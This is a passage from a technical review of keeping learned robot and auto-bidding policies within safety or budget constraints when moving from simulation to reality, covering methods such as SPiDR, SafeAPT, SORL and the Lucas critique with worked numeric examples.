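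Yang and colleagues tested their approach on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, using policies trained in a detailed simulator with domain randomisation. They wrote the barriers by hand rather than learning them, so the tests concern the sim-to-real gap. Without a filter, the robot walked around obstacles even when its operator's commands would have driven it into them. It also climbed stairs with 30 cm risers, where a policy trained without the safety filter and reward caught its feet and stumbled. Yang and colleagues give no trial counts or success rates for the robot, and they did not test it with the filter left on. The hardware results show that a policy can avoid obstacles after the filter is removed, but the resulting loss in performance is known only for the simulated point robot.

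## Training in simulation so that limits hold on the real machine

When engineers remove the safety filter, as Yang and colleagues did with their humanoid, only the policy's training keeps the robot within its limits. That training usually happens in a simulator, where a policy can stay within a limit only because the simulated floor or motor behaves better than the real one. Researchers working on this problem mostly take the constraint as given and try to close the sim-to-real gap.

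### Why a good average is not enough

With domain randomisation, the usual remedy, an engineer who doesn't know the friction of the real floor trains the policy across a range of plausible values. For a constrained problem, the policy has to solve

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J(\pi;\hat p_\xi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_C(\pi;c,\hat p_\xi)\big]\le\ell ,$$

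where $\xi$ stands for the physical parameters of one simulator, $\mu$ is the distribution they come from, and $\hat p_\xi$ is that simulator's dynamics. The limit applies to the average over all the simulators.

In an invented example, a delivery robot has a cost limit of 10 and the engineer considers two friction values equally likely. Three policies are available:

| Policy | Deliveries per hour | Cost, dry floor | Cost, slippery floor | Average cost |
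|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Medium | 24 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Slow | 15 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The fast policy meets the limit on average and makes the most deliveries, so training selects it. But the robot will work on only one floor, and if that floor is the slippery one, the expected cost is 20, twice the limit.

A robust CMDP replaces the average with the worst case over a set $\mathcal P$ of possible dynamics:

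$$\max_{p'\in\mathcal P} J_C(\pi;c,p')\le\ell .$$

When the set contains the two floors, this rules out the fast policy and selects the medium one. The protection covers only the floors in the set. If the real floor is wetter than either simulated floor and the medium policy's cost there is 14, the robot exceeds its limit again.

As and colleagues give an example in which every simulator is close to reality and domain randomisation still fails. A robot makes one choice and then stays for ever in either a rewarding state that costs 1 per step or a neutral state that costs nothing. In every simulator, action A leads to the costly state with a probability of 60 per cent and action B with 50 per cent, while the real probabilities are 70 and 60 per cent. With $\gamma=0.99$, action A has an expected cost of 59.4 in simulation and 69.3 in reality. If the limit is 59.4, training selects A, although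 only B is safe on the real machine. All the simulators in this example are identical, so taking the worst case over them would not help either. The worst case would have to be taken over a set that included dynamics no simulator had produced.

Widening the range of simulators is not always enough. As and colleagues varied a throttle parameter that determines how fast a simulated race car can drive. They widened its range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policy still broke the limit when they tested it in a more realistic simulator.

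Robust CMDPs are also harder to solve. The worst case for reward may differ from the worst case for cost. For example, a heavy load may slow the robot most, while a wet floor may cause the most collisions. As and colleagues note that methods with proofs typically require engineers to change their training software substantially, which has limited the use of these methods. RAMU, a robust algorithm by Queeney and Benosman, scales to complex simulated robots but has no formal safety guarantee.

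### Adding the simulators' disagreement to the cost

SPiDR, the algorithm that As and colleagues propose, keeps domain randomisation but raises the cost wherever the simulators may be wrong. Let $D_\xi(s,a)$ be the Wasserstein distance between the next states that simulator $\xi$ predicts and the real ones, which is the least average distance by which one would have to move the predicted states to match the real distribution. Let $L$ be the most by which the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between states. A mismatch in one step then changes the expected future cost by at most $\gamma L D_\xi(s,a)$.

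Adding these changes over a run gives

$$J_C(\pi;c,p)\ \le\ \mathbb E_{\xi}\Big[J_C(\pi;c,\hat p_\xi)+\mathbb E\sum_t\gamma^t\,\gamma L\,D_\xi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The left side is the real cost. The right side is the simulated cost plus a term that grows with the mismatch in dynamics, both calculated along simulated runs. Small errors add up quickly. If $L$ is 5 per metre, $\gamma=0.99$ and the simulator misplaces the robot by 1 cm at every step, the second term is 4.95. To guarantee a real cost of at most 10, the simulated cost must then be below about 5.

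An engineer can therefore train with the larger cost $c+\gamma L\max_\xi D_\xi$, and any policy that meets the limit under this cost also meets it in reality. The formula from As and colleagues multiplies the penalty by a further $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is more than this derivation requires, so the guarantee still holds.

Nobody can calculate this penalty before deployment, because $D_\xi$ depends on the real dynamics. SPiDR replaces it with a quantity that needs only simulators. At each step of a training run, the algorithm gives the same state and action to $n$ randomly drawn simulators and measures how far apart their predictions are:

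$$v(s,a)=\sum_j\operatorname{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big),\qquad \tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a).$$

Here $s'_{i,j}$ is component $j$ of the next state in simulator $i$, and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. One simulator advances the run, and the others only supply predictions. The rest of the training procedure stays the same, so engineers can use SPiDR with common learning algorithms.

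Suppose two simulators predict positions 40 cm apart after a fast turn and 4 cm apart after a slow one. The variances are 0.04 and 0.0004, so with $\lambda=50$ the fast turn adds 2 to the cost and the slow turn adds 0.02. In the delivery example, if the penalties over a run totalled 12, 6 and 2 for the fast, medium and slow policies, the penalised costs would be 22, 11 and 4. Only the slow policy would meet the limit of 10, with some room to spare on a floor wetter than the simulated ones.

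The penalty may also keep the robot away from actions that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation, and a large penalty may leave no policy that meets the limit. In that case, As and colleagues say, the engineer needs a better simulator or a method that learns cautiously on the real system.

### What the guarantee requires

The proof for the ideal penalty assumes that $L$ is finite, so a tiny change in the state can never cause a jump in the expected cost. Many practical costs do jump. In the hardware experiments by As and colleagues, one cost goes from 0 to 1 when a leg joint crosses a line, and another appears suddenly when a car touches an obstacle. The theorem does not strictly cover either case, and the evidence for SPiDR on those robots is experimental.

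Using disagreement in place of the true mismatch requires more assumptions. The most important is that reality lies near the simulated range. As and colleagues express this as a limit on how much the real dynamics can differ from the average of the simulators, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two probability distributions. The divergence is infinite if something that can happen in reality has zero probability in the simulators. So if only friction varies and the simulators cover values from 0.4 to 0.7, a real floor with a friction of 0.3 can break the assumption.

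The proof also assumes a bounded state space and a minimum average spread in the simulators' predictions at every state and action. The minimum spread is necessary because $v$ is a squared distance, so when the predictions move ten times closer together, the penalty falls by a factor of a hundred and could become far too small to cover the real mismatch. With a guaranteed minimum spread, a large enough $\lambda$ makes up for this, but the theorem does not provide a value of $\lambda$ to use in practice.

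The simulators may all share the same mistake. If they all leave out tyre slip, for example, their predictions can agree closely and still be wrong. As and colleagues tested this by training a race car policy in simplified simulators that ignored the forces between tyre and ground, then running it in a simulator that included them. SPiDR was the only one of four methods that satisfied the constraint. Its penalty on disagreement may help in such cases because the simulators also disagree more where motion is sensitive to small changes. When a cart had to swing up a pole and balance it, disagreement was generally larger for stronger actions and peaked near the upright position, where any small error in the model makes the pole fall a different way.

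As and colleagues also compared the penalty with the actual rise in cost between the training and test simulators. The penalty was larger than the rise in all six tasks, though only barely in the humanoid walking task. Eight simulators per step were enough to stay within the limit in the three tasks where they varied the number, and even 32 lengthened training only slightly.

### SPiDR on a race car and a four-legged robot

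In hardware tests, As and colleagues ran policies trained only in simulation on a small remote-controlled race car for five trials and on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, for ten. The car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving its arena, and the cost of a collision increased with the car's speed. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn. Its cost was 1 for every time step in which any joint was in the outer 25 per cent of its range, since extreme leg positions can make the legs collide and the robot fall.

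Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both real robots, while SPiDR's policies met it on both. On the car, SPiDR also earned more reward, because the policies from domain randomisation drove faster and often overshot the goal. On the Go1, the two methods lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and reality. The result on the Go1 held with a different learning algorithm.

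On the Go1, RAMU followed the commands in only 12 per cent of trials (standard error 4.8 percentage points) and the robot fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without a fall. This result does not cleanly compare worst-case training with a disagreement penalty, because RAMU trained in a single simulator without domain randomisation. As and colleagues acknowledge that combining the two might transfer better.

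A simpler alternative is to train with a stricter limit. As and colleagues tried this on the car with limits of 7.5 and 0. The cost on the real car fell but still exceeded the original limit, and with a limit of 0, training found no policy that met the limit even in simulation. A stricter limit also applies the same margin everywhere, while SPiDR's penalty is largest where the simulators are least reliable.

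SPiDR needed some real trials to reach this performance. As and colleagues begin with a range of $\lambda$ that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They test the largest value on the real robot and reduce it until the real cost comes close to the limit. They argue that the first deployment is already safe if the starting value is large enough, and that the later trials only improve performance. However, the engineer has to judge from experience whether it is large enough. On a machine that could injure someone at the first attempt, much of the safety that the theorem appears to guarantee depends on this judgement.

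### Choosing among simulated policies with real trials

Some machines can afford a few careful attempts. Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *SafeAPT*, use such attempts to correct the simulator's predictions about safety. Their algorithm prepares a large collection of policies in simulation and then chooses among them on the real robot:

1. Divide the possible outcomes into cells, such as the places where a puck might come to rest.
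2. For each cell, search for the policy with the best safety score, taking the lowest score that each policy gets across a sample of simulated physical conditions.
3. On the real robot, predict the reward and safety score of every policy with two Gaussian processes that start from the simulated results.
4. Run the policy with the greatest expected improvement in reward among those that pass a cautious safety test.
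5. Update both predictions with the real result and return to step 4.

The safety test in step 4 requires

$$\mu_c-\kappa\sigma_c\ \ge\ m_{\min},$$

where $\mu_c$ is the predicted safety score, $\sigma_c$ its uncertainty, and $m_{\min}$ the lowest acceptable score. For example, suppose a puck must stay at least 10 cm from the edge of a table and $\kappa=2$. The algorithm may try a strike with a predicted distance of 25 cm and an uncertainty of 5 cm, because 25 − 10 = 15 cm. If the uncertainty is 10 cm, the same prediction fails the test.

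If the Gaussian process correctly estimates both the score and its uncertainty, each trial with $\kappa=2$ has at most a 2.3 per cent chance of a violation. Over 15 independent trials at that level, the chance of at least one violation would be 29 per cent. A higher $\kappa$ reduces the risk but stops the robot from trying policies that might work better.

Kaushik and colleagues tested the method on a Kuka arm that used a floorball stick to hit an ice hockey puck across a whiteboard. The simulated friction ranged from 0.4 to 0.7, and the algorithm had no information about the real value. They repeated the experiment eight times with 15 strikes each:

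| Method | Average violations in 15 strikes | Best reward before a violation (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0 | 0.97 |
| Without updating the safety prediction | 4.4 | 0.89 |
| With only one simulated friction value | 3.0 | 0.79 |
| Searching without a prepared collection | 0.72 | 0.43 |

The second row is evidence that worst-case planning in simulation does not reliably prevent violations. That version used the worst safety scores across the simulated conditions, and it still broke the limit in more than a quarter of its strikes. Updating the safety prediction with real results removed the violations in this experiment, but not in all others. In a simulated task where an arm had to avoid four forbidden areas, SafeAPT averaged 0.33 violations in 20 attempts.

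### A more realistic stage before deployment

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) adds a training stage between the first simulator and the real building. The robot navigates indoors with a colour camera and no depth sensor. The middle stage, called Lab, is fine-tuning in a high-fidelity simulator, according to As and colleagues, who list the amount of computation it needs as a disadvantage.

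The robot uses a switching filter based on reachability, like those described earlier, in which a learned safety critic determines when a backup policy takes over. This critic learns from near misses as well as failures, whereas earlier critics learned only from whether a failure occurred. Hsu and colleagues report that the new critic marks a thicker unsafe region around obstacles and greatly reduces violations, both in the Lab stage and on the real robot.

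Before deployment, they use a statistical framework called PAC-Bayes to calculate a lower bound on how well the robot will do in places it has not seen. *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives* (2020) had earlier applied the framework to drones. After training on 4,000 obstacle courses, the drone was guaranteed, with probability 0.99, to get through at least 78.45 per cent of new courses on average. It could therefore fail on about one new course in five without contradicting the guarantee, and the bound does not identify which courses those will be.

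Hsu and colleagues' *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* reports lower bounds of between 70 and 90 per cent on an indoor robot's performance and safety. The bounds account for worst-case safety in each environment, but bounds of this type assume that new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments. If the training rooms are simulated, the bounds cover real rooms only to the extent that real rooms could have come from that distribution.

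Hsu and colleagues tested the learned critic and the backup policy together by running the robot three times in each of ten real indoor spaces that were not in the simulator. *Shield-Loco* (2026), a study of safety filters for legged robots, accepts that learned shields of this kind perform well under their training conditions but considers them vulnerable under others. A new building is most likely to differ from the training rooms in features that the designers of those rooms did not think to vary.

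### A quadrotor in two simulators and in the air

A second simulator can also be used for testing instead of training. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to fly a drone between cylindrical obstacles, then moved it to a more detailed simulator and finally to a real quadrotor, without retraining at either step. The positions and sizes of the obstacles were given.

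Their constraint concentrates on the most dangerous moments of a flight. A step has a cost $c_t$ of about 1 at an obstacle's surface, more inside the obstacle and less further away. The score for a flight of $T$ steps is

$$C=\frac1\kappa\log\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}e^{\kappa c_t}\Big),$$

which lies between the average and the maximum of the step costs. With $\kappa=20$, a flight of 300 steps that touches an obstacle once and is otherwise far from danger has an average cost of 0.003 but a score of 0.71. The training limit for the score, which the method also combines across flights, was 0.35. A flight that stayed 26 cm from the nearest obstacle throughout would have exactly that score.

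Tan and colleagues compared training methods on 10,240 simulated flights, each with obstacles between the start and the goal:

| Training method | Flights that entered an obstacle | Flights that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty weight of 4 | 99.23% | 100% |
| Fixed penalty weight of 32 | 0.29% | 19.4% |
| Limit of 5 on total cost | 4.12% | 10.3% |
| Limit of 40 on total cost | 92.75% | 97.7% |
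| Earlier method with its own fixed penalty | 0.00% | 100% |
| Tan and colleagues' method | 0.44% | 100% |

The limits on total cost performed badly because a long flight at a safe distance can accumulate as much cost as a short collision. The earlier fixed-penalty method was the safest here, but it kept much further from obstacles and followed the requested velocity less closely. When the researchers doubled the number of obstacles and narrowed the gaps, the fixed-penalty method reached the goal in only 58.3 per cent of flights, compared with 99.0 per cent for the new method. A flight could hit an obstacle and still count as reaching the goal, and in these denser courses the worst 5 per cent of the new method's flights went at least 19 cm into an obstacle.

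Tan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their procedure repeatedly comes as close as desired to meeting its limit during training. The proof covers only the dynamics of the training simulator. In the 10,240 test flights, which used those same dynamics, the new method's average score was 0.571, well above the limit of 0.35. These flights were longer than those in training and always had obstacles in the way. A change in tasks can therefore cause a policy to miss its limit even without a sim-to-real gap.

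The next test used Gazebo, a robot simulator, with PX4, the flight-control software that also runs on the real drone. The training simulator assumes that the drone reaches each commanded rotation rate within one step, but PX4 adds a separate controller that takes time to respond.

| Measure | Training simulator | Gazebo with PX4 | Real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in following the requested velocity | 0.068 | 0.077 | 0.096 |
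| Average constraint score | 0.669 | 0.863 | 0.836 |
| Mean deepest incursion into an obstacle | 0.1 mm | 18.8 mm | none |

In 100 Gazebo flights, the deepest incursion was 97.1 mm. The mean incursion became 188 times as deep, because the policy flew close to the obstacles and had little clearance to lose. The velocity error rose by only 13 per cent, so an engineer who checked only that figure would have overestimated how well the policy had transferred.

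The real-world results in the table cover a tenth of the Gazebo test cases, too few to establish a low failure rate. In another real-world test, the drone flew a continuous circuit of 12 legs around four obstacles, with gaps as narrow as 1.01 m. It reached all 12 goals, but on one leg it went up to 8 cm into one of the virtual cylinders that the policy and the researchers used to calculate clearance. The physical obstacles only stood in for these cylinders, so the drone did not necessarily hit anything.

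Tan and colleagues suggest enlarging the obstacles during training by a margin that matches the incursions seen in Gazebo. A margin of 10 cm would have covered the incursions of 9.71 cm in Gazebo and 8 cm in real flight, provided the flight errors stayed the same. The real drone would need a further margin for its size, because the study measures clearance from the drone's centre of mass. If the frame extends 15 cm from the centre, the rotors touch an obstacle while the calculated clearance is still 15 cm.

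### When the constraint is also learned

Like As and colleagues, the other three teams start from a given constraint, so their guarantees do not cover errors in that constraint either. Kaushik and colleagues supply the function that scores safety, and Tan and colleagues supply the obstacles. Hsu and colleagues learn which situations lead to failure, but they supply the definition of failure.

For a learned cost $\hat c$, SPiDR's bound needs another term. If $\hat c$ is wrong by at most $\eta$ at any step, then

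$$J_C(\pi;c,p)\le J_C(\pi;\hat c,p)+\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.1 per step can add 10 to the cost, which would use up the delivery robot's entire limit. The engineer could train with a limit reduced by $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, but cannot estimate $\eta$ by adding more simulators if they all calculate cost with the same learned function.

The disagreement penalty doesn't fill this gap either, because it measures uncertainty about motion. Suppose the delivery robot's learned constraint wrongly treats a stairwell as safe, as could happen in the three-by-three grid. If the simulators all have a flat floor there, their predictions will agree closely, and SPiDR will add almost no penalty for driving into the stairwell.

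## When the simulated system is a market

SPiDR and similar methods assume that the real dynamics stay the same when the policy changes, even if engineers know those dynamics only roughly. A robot's new policy doesn't make the floor more slippery, for example. In a market, however, other people's decisions are part of the dynamics. A company that bids more for advertising space can raise the price it pays, and its rivals may then change how they bid.

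A simulator can treat the effect of a bid on a price as ordinary dynamics. Rivals who adapt are harder to simulate because the dynamics then depend on the policy. Write $p_\pi$ for the dynamics of the market once it has adjusted to policy $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ for the baseline policy that produced the data. For a given cost function, the difference between real and simulated cost is

$$J_C(\pi;c,p_\pi)-J_C(\pi;c,\hat p)=\big[J_C(\pi;c,p_\pi)-J_C(\pi;c,p_{\pi_0})\big]+\big[J_C(\pi;c,p_{\pi_0})-J_C(\pi;c,\hat p)\big].$$

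The first bracket measures how the market responds to the new policy, and the second measures how much the simulator differs from the market as it was under the old policy. Engineers can partly check the second against old records, but those records contain no direct evidence about the first.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas gave this problem its first full statement in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). He argued that a relationship estimated from past data may break down when a government bases a policy on it, because people change their decisions in response. This argument is now known as the Lucas critique, but *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) notes that Lucas acknowledged in his paper that the main point was not entirely original.

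The classic example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. In a simple model,

$$U=U^*-b\,(i-i^e),$$

where $U$ is unemployment, $U^*$ its normal level, $i$ inflation, $i^e$ the inflation that people expect, and $b$ a positive number. Suppose that $U^*$ is 5 per cent, $b$ is 0.5 and people expect 2 per cent inflation. If inflation is actually 4 per cent, unemployment falls to 4 per cent. An economist with data from such years might advise the government to keep inflation at 4 per cent permanently. But people would come to expect it, and unemployment would return to 5 per cent. The estimate was correct under the old policy, so collecting more data from the same years would not have revealed the problem.

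Learned constraints can fail in the same way. Saez-Gallego and Morales used past prices to estimate the limits on a pool of buildings' electricity use. If a utility designed a new tariff based on those limits, some owners might install batteries, and the limits would no longer apply.

### Bidding for advertisements within a budget

Online advertising is a useful test case because researchers have compared simulated and live results for the same policies. Each time a shopper opens a page, the platform auctions the advertising space on it. Advertisers can't judge every auction themselves, so they give an automated bidder a budget. Mou, Huo and colleagues (2022), in *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding*, describe the problem that such a bidder faces on the platforms of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company:

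$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{t=1}^T c_t\le B .$$

At each step $t$, the policy chooses a bid level $a_t$, the amount it will pay per unit of an opportunity's estimated value. The reward $r_t$ is the total value of the opportunities it wins, $c_t$ is what they cost, and $B$ is the budget. The policy's state includes the money left, the money spent and the time left. The budget is a hard constraint on every run, but it is easy to enforce because bidding stops when the money runs out. It is harder to avoid spending the money too early or on poor opportunities.

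Alibaba's ad auction has two stages. The platform first roughly estimates how much the ad space is worth to each of about a million advertisers and keeps around a hundred. It then estimates the value more accurately for those advertisers and sells the space to the highest bidder.

The simulator replays one advertiser's records from the second stage. Each record contains an opportunity's value and price, and the policy wins if it bids more than that price. Mou and colleagues identify two main gaps between this simulator and the real auction:

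- The simulator omits the first stage, which produces too much data to replay. Opportunities that the advertiser lost there are missing, so a higher bid in the simulator cannot bring them back.
- The simulator keeps market prices fixed, while real prices depend on what all the advertisers bid.

An invented example shows how the missing first stage can mislead. An advertiser has a budget of 3 yuan and is considering raising its bid from 1.0 to 1.5. Four opportunities arise during the day, each worth one unit of value:

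| Opportunity | Price in yuan | In the simulator's records? |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0.8 | Yes |
| Midday | 1.4 | No, lost in the first stage at the old bid |
| Afternoon | 0.9 | Yes |
| Evening | 1.3 | Yes |

The old bid wins the morning and afternoon opportunities for 1.7 yuan. In the simulator, the higher bid wins all three recorded opportunities for exactly 3 yuan, gaining 50 per cent more value. In the real auction, it also gets through the first stage at midday and pays 1.4 yuan. That leaves 0.8 yuan, too little for either of the later opportunities. The advertiser wins the same two units of value as with the old bid but pays 2.2 yuan. It stays within budget in both cases, so checking the constraint would not reveal the simulator's error.

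### Ten policies in the simulator and in live auctions

Mou and colleagues compared ten bidding policies in the simulator and in live A/B tests, which run two policies at the same time on different shares of the traffic or advertisers. A policy's simulated score is the value it won divided by the most any policy could have won with every price known in advance.

| Policy | Simulated score | Rank in simulator | Live result | Rank live |
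|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9118 | 1 | −2.5% | 9 |
| 2 | 0.8731 | 2 | +3.1% | 6 |
| 3 | 0.8656 | 3 | −3.2% | 10 |
| 4 | 0.8656 | 4 | +1.2% | 7 |
| 5 | 0.8594 | 5 | +4.3% | 2= |
| 6 | 0.8563 | 6 | +4.3% | 2= |
| 7 | 0.8535 | 7 | +4.4% | 1 |
| 8 | 0.8434 | 8 | −1.5% | 8 |
| 9 | 0.8428 | 9 | +3.6% | 5 |
| 10 | 0.8111 | 10 | +3.8% | 4 |

The policy that scored best in simulation came ninth in the live tests, and the one that scored seventh came first. Choosing the policy with the best simulated score would have given a result of −2.5 per cent, while choosing at random would have given +1.75 per cent on average.

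A rank correlation summarises how well the two orders agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. If $d$ is the difference between a policy's two ranks, and the two policies tied for second place each get a rank of 2.5, the squared differences add up to 244.5. The correlation is then

$$1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times244.5}{10\times99}\approx-0.5 .$$

This doesn't prove that a higher simulated score leads to a worse live result. If the two rankings were unrelated, ten policies would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 15 per cent of the time. The approximate 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.85 to +0.2, so if these ten policies are typical of those engineers consider, the simulator is unlikely to be a good guide for choosing among them.

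All ten simulated scores lie between 0.81 and 0.92, so the simulator might still distinguish a reasonable policy from a terrible one. The published table gives no margins of error for the live results, and some of the closer ranks could change in a repeat test. Because the budget was given, the comparison is evidence of the sim-to-real gap and not of constraint error.

### Exploring near a trusted bid

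Mou and colleagues responded by training on data from the real auction instead of the simulator. Their framework, SORL, starts from a trusted policy $\mu_s$ that is already in use. For part of the day, it tries other bids within a distance $\xi$ of the trusted one:

$$\mu_s(s_t)-\xi\ \le\ a_t\ \le\ \mu_s(s_t)+\xi,\qquad \xi\le\frac{\varepsilon_s}{L_Q\,\gamma^{t_1}\,\Delta T}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_s$ is the most value the platform will accept losing in a day, which Mou and colleagues set at 5 per cent of the value won by the trusted policy. Exploration starts at step $t_1$ and lasts $\Delta T$ steps. The number $L_Q$ is the most value that can be lost per unit of change in the bid. Each exploration step therefore loses at most $L_Q\xi$, and the formula keeps the total loss within $\varepsilon_s$.

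Suppose the trusted policy wins 1,000 units of value a day, so the acceptable loss is 50 units. If changing the bid by one yuan in one step can lose at most 20 units and exploration lasts ten steps, then, ignoring discounting, the bid may vary by 50/(20 × 10) = 0.25 yuan either way. Exploring for 20 steps would halve that range.

The bound on lost value is

$$L_Q=(k_1+k_2)\big[v_M+\gamma(k_3+k_4)p_M\big],$$

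where $v_M$ and $p_M$ are the highest value and price of a single opportunity. The first assumption is that the number of opportunities a bid wins is at most $k_1a_t$ in the first stage and $k_2a_t$ in the second. The other is that a small change in the money left or spent changes the expected future value by at most $k_3$ or $k_4$ per yuan.

The first assumption, as stated, is too weak for the theorem. The proof needs a limit on how many extra opportunities a small increase in the bid can win, but the assumption limits only the total number won relative to the bid. If ten opportunities each cost exactly 1 yuan, raising the bid from 0.99 to 1.00 yuan increases the number won from zero to ten. The assumption still holds, because the number won never exceeds ten times the bid. Such a limit on increases may be a reasonable approximation when thousands of opportunities have different prices.

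SORL combines given and learned limits. The advertiser sets the budget, and the platform sets the acceptable loss of 5 per cent. The range of safe bids is learned, because it depends on a trusted policy trained by an algorithm and on constants that describe the market. If those constants are too low, the range will be too wide, and the real loss may exceed 5 per cent even if every bid stays within it. The theory also considers only one advertiser in an unchanging market, so it doesn't cover the effect on prices when thousands of advertisers explore at once.

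Within the allowed range, SORL favours bids that the policy in training rates highly. In a live test with 1,300 advertisers, this exploration reduced the value they won by 1.83 per cent compared with the trusted policy, while ordinary random exploration reduced it by 3.32 per cent. Both losses were below the 5 per cent limit.

Mou and colleagues then collected data from 10,000 advertisers over several rounds and tested the resulting policies on 1,500. The first policy, trained only on records of the trusted policy before any exploration, won 3.20 per cent more value than an existing policy trained in the simulator. The policies from the three rounds of exploration that followed won 3.41, 3.57 and 3.75 per cent more than that existing policy. Most of the gain therefore came from replacing simulated data with real data, and exploration added about half a percentage point.

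That half point may not be reliable. In another live test, the team repeated its training method with ten different random seeds, which determine the random choices made during training. The results ranged from −0.53 to +3.01 per cent and averaged about 1.3 per cent. Changing only the seed could therefore affect the outcome more than three rounds of exploration did.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory-wise Iterative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Auto-bidding*, object that limits like SORL's exclude good bids along with dangerous ones. They instead set a minimum for the whole day's value and adjust how freely the bidder explores at each step, based on the value won so far and a prediction of the value still to come. If the minimum is 950 units, a bidder that has won 600 and is predicted to win another 400 can risk 50, while one that has won 560 and is predicted to win another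 390 can't risk any. This permits bolder bids on good days, but the safety rule now depends on a learned prediction.

The same team found that randomly changing individual bids produces few unusually successful days to learn from. A policy that tries to spend its budget evenly follows a randomly raised bid with a lower one, which cancels much of the change. Li and colleagues therefore change the policy's parameters once, at the start of the day, so that the change affects all of that day's bids consistently.

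### Better simulators and offline learning

Other researchers have tried to build simulators that represent the market better. *AIGB-R1* (2026) trains its bidder in a simulated auction with about 500,000 opportunities per bidding period. The bidder competes with automated rivals that use several different algorithms, so prices no longer come from a fixed list. *AIGB-R1* checks the simulator by replaying complete bidding records and comparing the simulated value and sales with the recorded ones at each step. This tests how well the simulator reproduces the old market, but not how real rivals would adapt to a new bidder.

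*PlatformBid* (2026) argues for using simulated benchmarks to guide deployment decisions. Its data come from AuctionNet, a public bidding dataset whose patterns of spending and predicted purchases resemble those in live traffic. The paper's strongest evidence is that a method called BidFlow improved a measure called target cost by 0.68 per cent on the live system of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. That is encouraging, but one successful method can't show whether the benchmark ranks methods correctly. Policies 2, 4 and 5 of the ten in the table also did well in both the simulator and the live tests.

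A more direct way to test a simulator is to check whether it predicts the effects of real changes. *SimGym* (2026) uses AI agents as simulated online shoppers and reports that, across 20 shops, the agents' responses to changes correlated highly with shifts in how often human shoppers added products to their baskets. The test protocol, described in a later paper also titled *SimGym* (2026), excludes cases where prices or promotions changed along with the page design, because these would obscure the design's effect. The results therefore provide little evidence about how the simulated shoppers would respond to a new pricing policy.

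Offline learning avoids the simulator by training on records of real auctions. *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) reports about 3 per cent more sales than an earlier method in simulated and live tests on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. In *Expert-Guided Diffusion Planner for Auto-Bidding* (2025), a new bidder increased conversions (cases where an ad led to the desired result) by 11.29 per cent and revenue by 12.35 per cent in a one-week live test. That test covered a selected batch of the lowest-cost campaigns, so other campaigns might not benefit as much.

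Real records can still differ from the conditions in which a policy operates. Regatti, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL With Resource Constrained Online Deployment*, point out that a company can spend hours adding detail to its records, while a bidder may have only a fraction of a second to process information before acting. Their method trains a teacher policy on the full records, then trains a second policy to imitate the teacher using only the information available during deployment.

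The strongest live evidence for offline learning in bidding comes from Meta. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that Meta collected data by randomly varying its existing bids by about 5 per cent. This reduced performance on the affected traffic by about half a per cent for two weeks. An algorithm then used the data to adjust a couple of dozen parameters in the existing bidding formula. Meta used a simulator only to choose which trained version to test.

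The chosen version gained more than 0.5 per cent in the simulator. In two week-long live tests, each with about 50 billion advertisement views, it gained 0.17 and 0.16 per cent. Both 95 per cent confidence intervals excluded zero; the first ran from 0.05 to 0.30 per cent. The simulator correctly predicted an improvement but appears to have overestimated its size by a factor of three.

Even a large live test may not show how a market will respond when everyone adopts the new policy. Rawat describes an earlier Alibaba system that increased purchases per unit of advertising cost by 35.04 per cent for ten advertisers who were bidding on different keywords. When a thousand competing advertisers used it, the gain was only 6.29 per cent. A version that also rewarded each bidder for the total value won by all the advertisers achieved 13.01 per cent with the same thousand. Competition may not explain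 the whole difference between the first two results, because those tests involved different advertisers.

Short tests also give rivals little time to adapt. *AHBid* (2026), for example, reports a two-week live comparison. The two versions in a test can also affect each other if one learns from data that the other produced. *BAFF* (2026) proposes ways to filter such data and tests them in a simulated auction where the researchers know what the new version would have learned without interference.

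### Hotels, ride-hailing and inventory

Rawat's survey also covers learned systems in other parts of the economy, including the cooling of buildings. One of them gave a learned limit to a conventional optimiser. China Lodging Group, a budget hotel chain, had to divide its unsold rooms among direct customers, members, travel agencies and other groups that receive different discounts. An algorithm learned the best average discount, $\hat d$, from completed bookings. The optimiser then solved

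$$\max_{x\ge0}\ \sum_k w_kx_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_kx_k=C,\qquad\sum_k\delta_kx_k\le\hat d\,C,$$

where $x_k$ is the number of rooms for group $k$, $w_k$ the hotel's preference for that group, $\delta_k$ the group's discount and $C$ the number of rooms left. The number of rooms is a given limit, while the maximum average discount is learned. If 40 rooms remain, the learned maximum is 20 per cent, and the only groups are direct customers at 10 per cent off and agencies at 30 per cent off, then at most 20 rooms can go to agencies.

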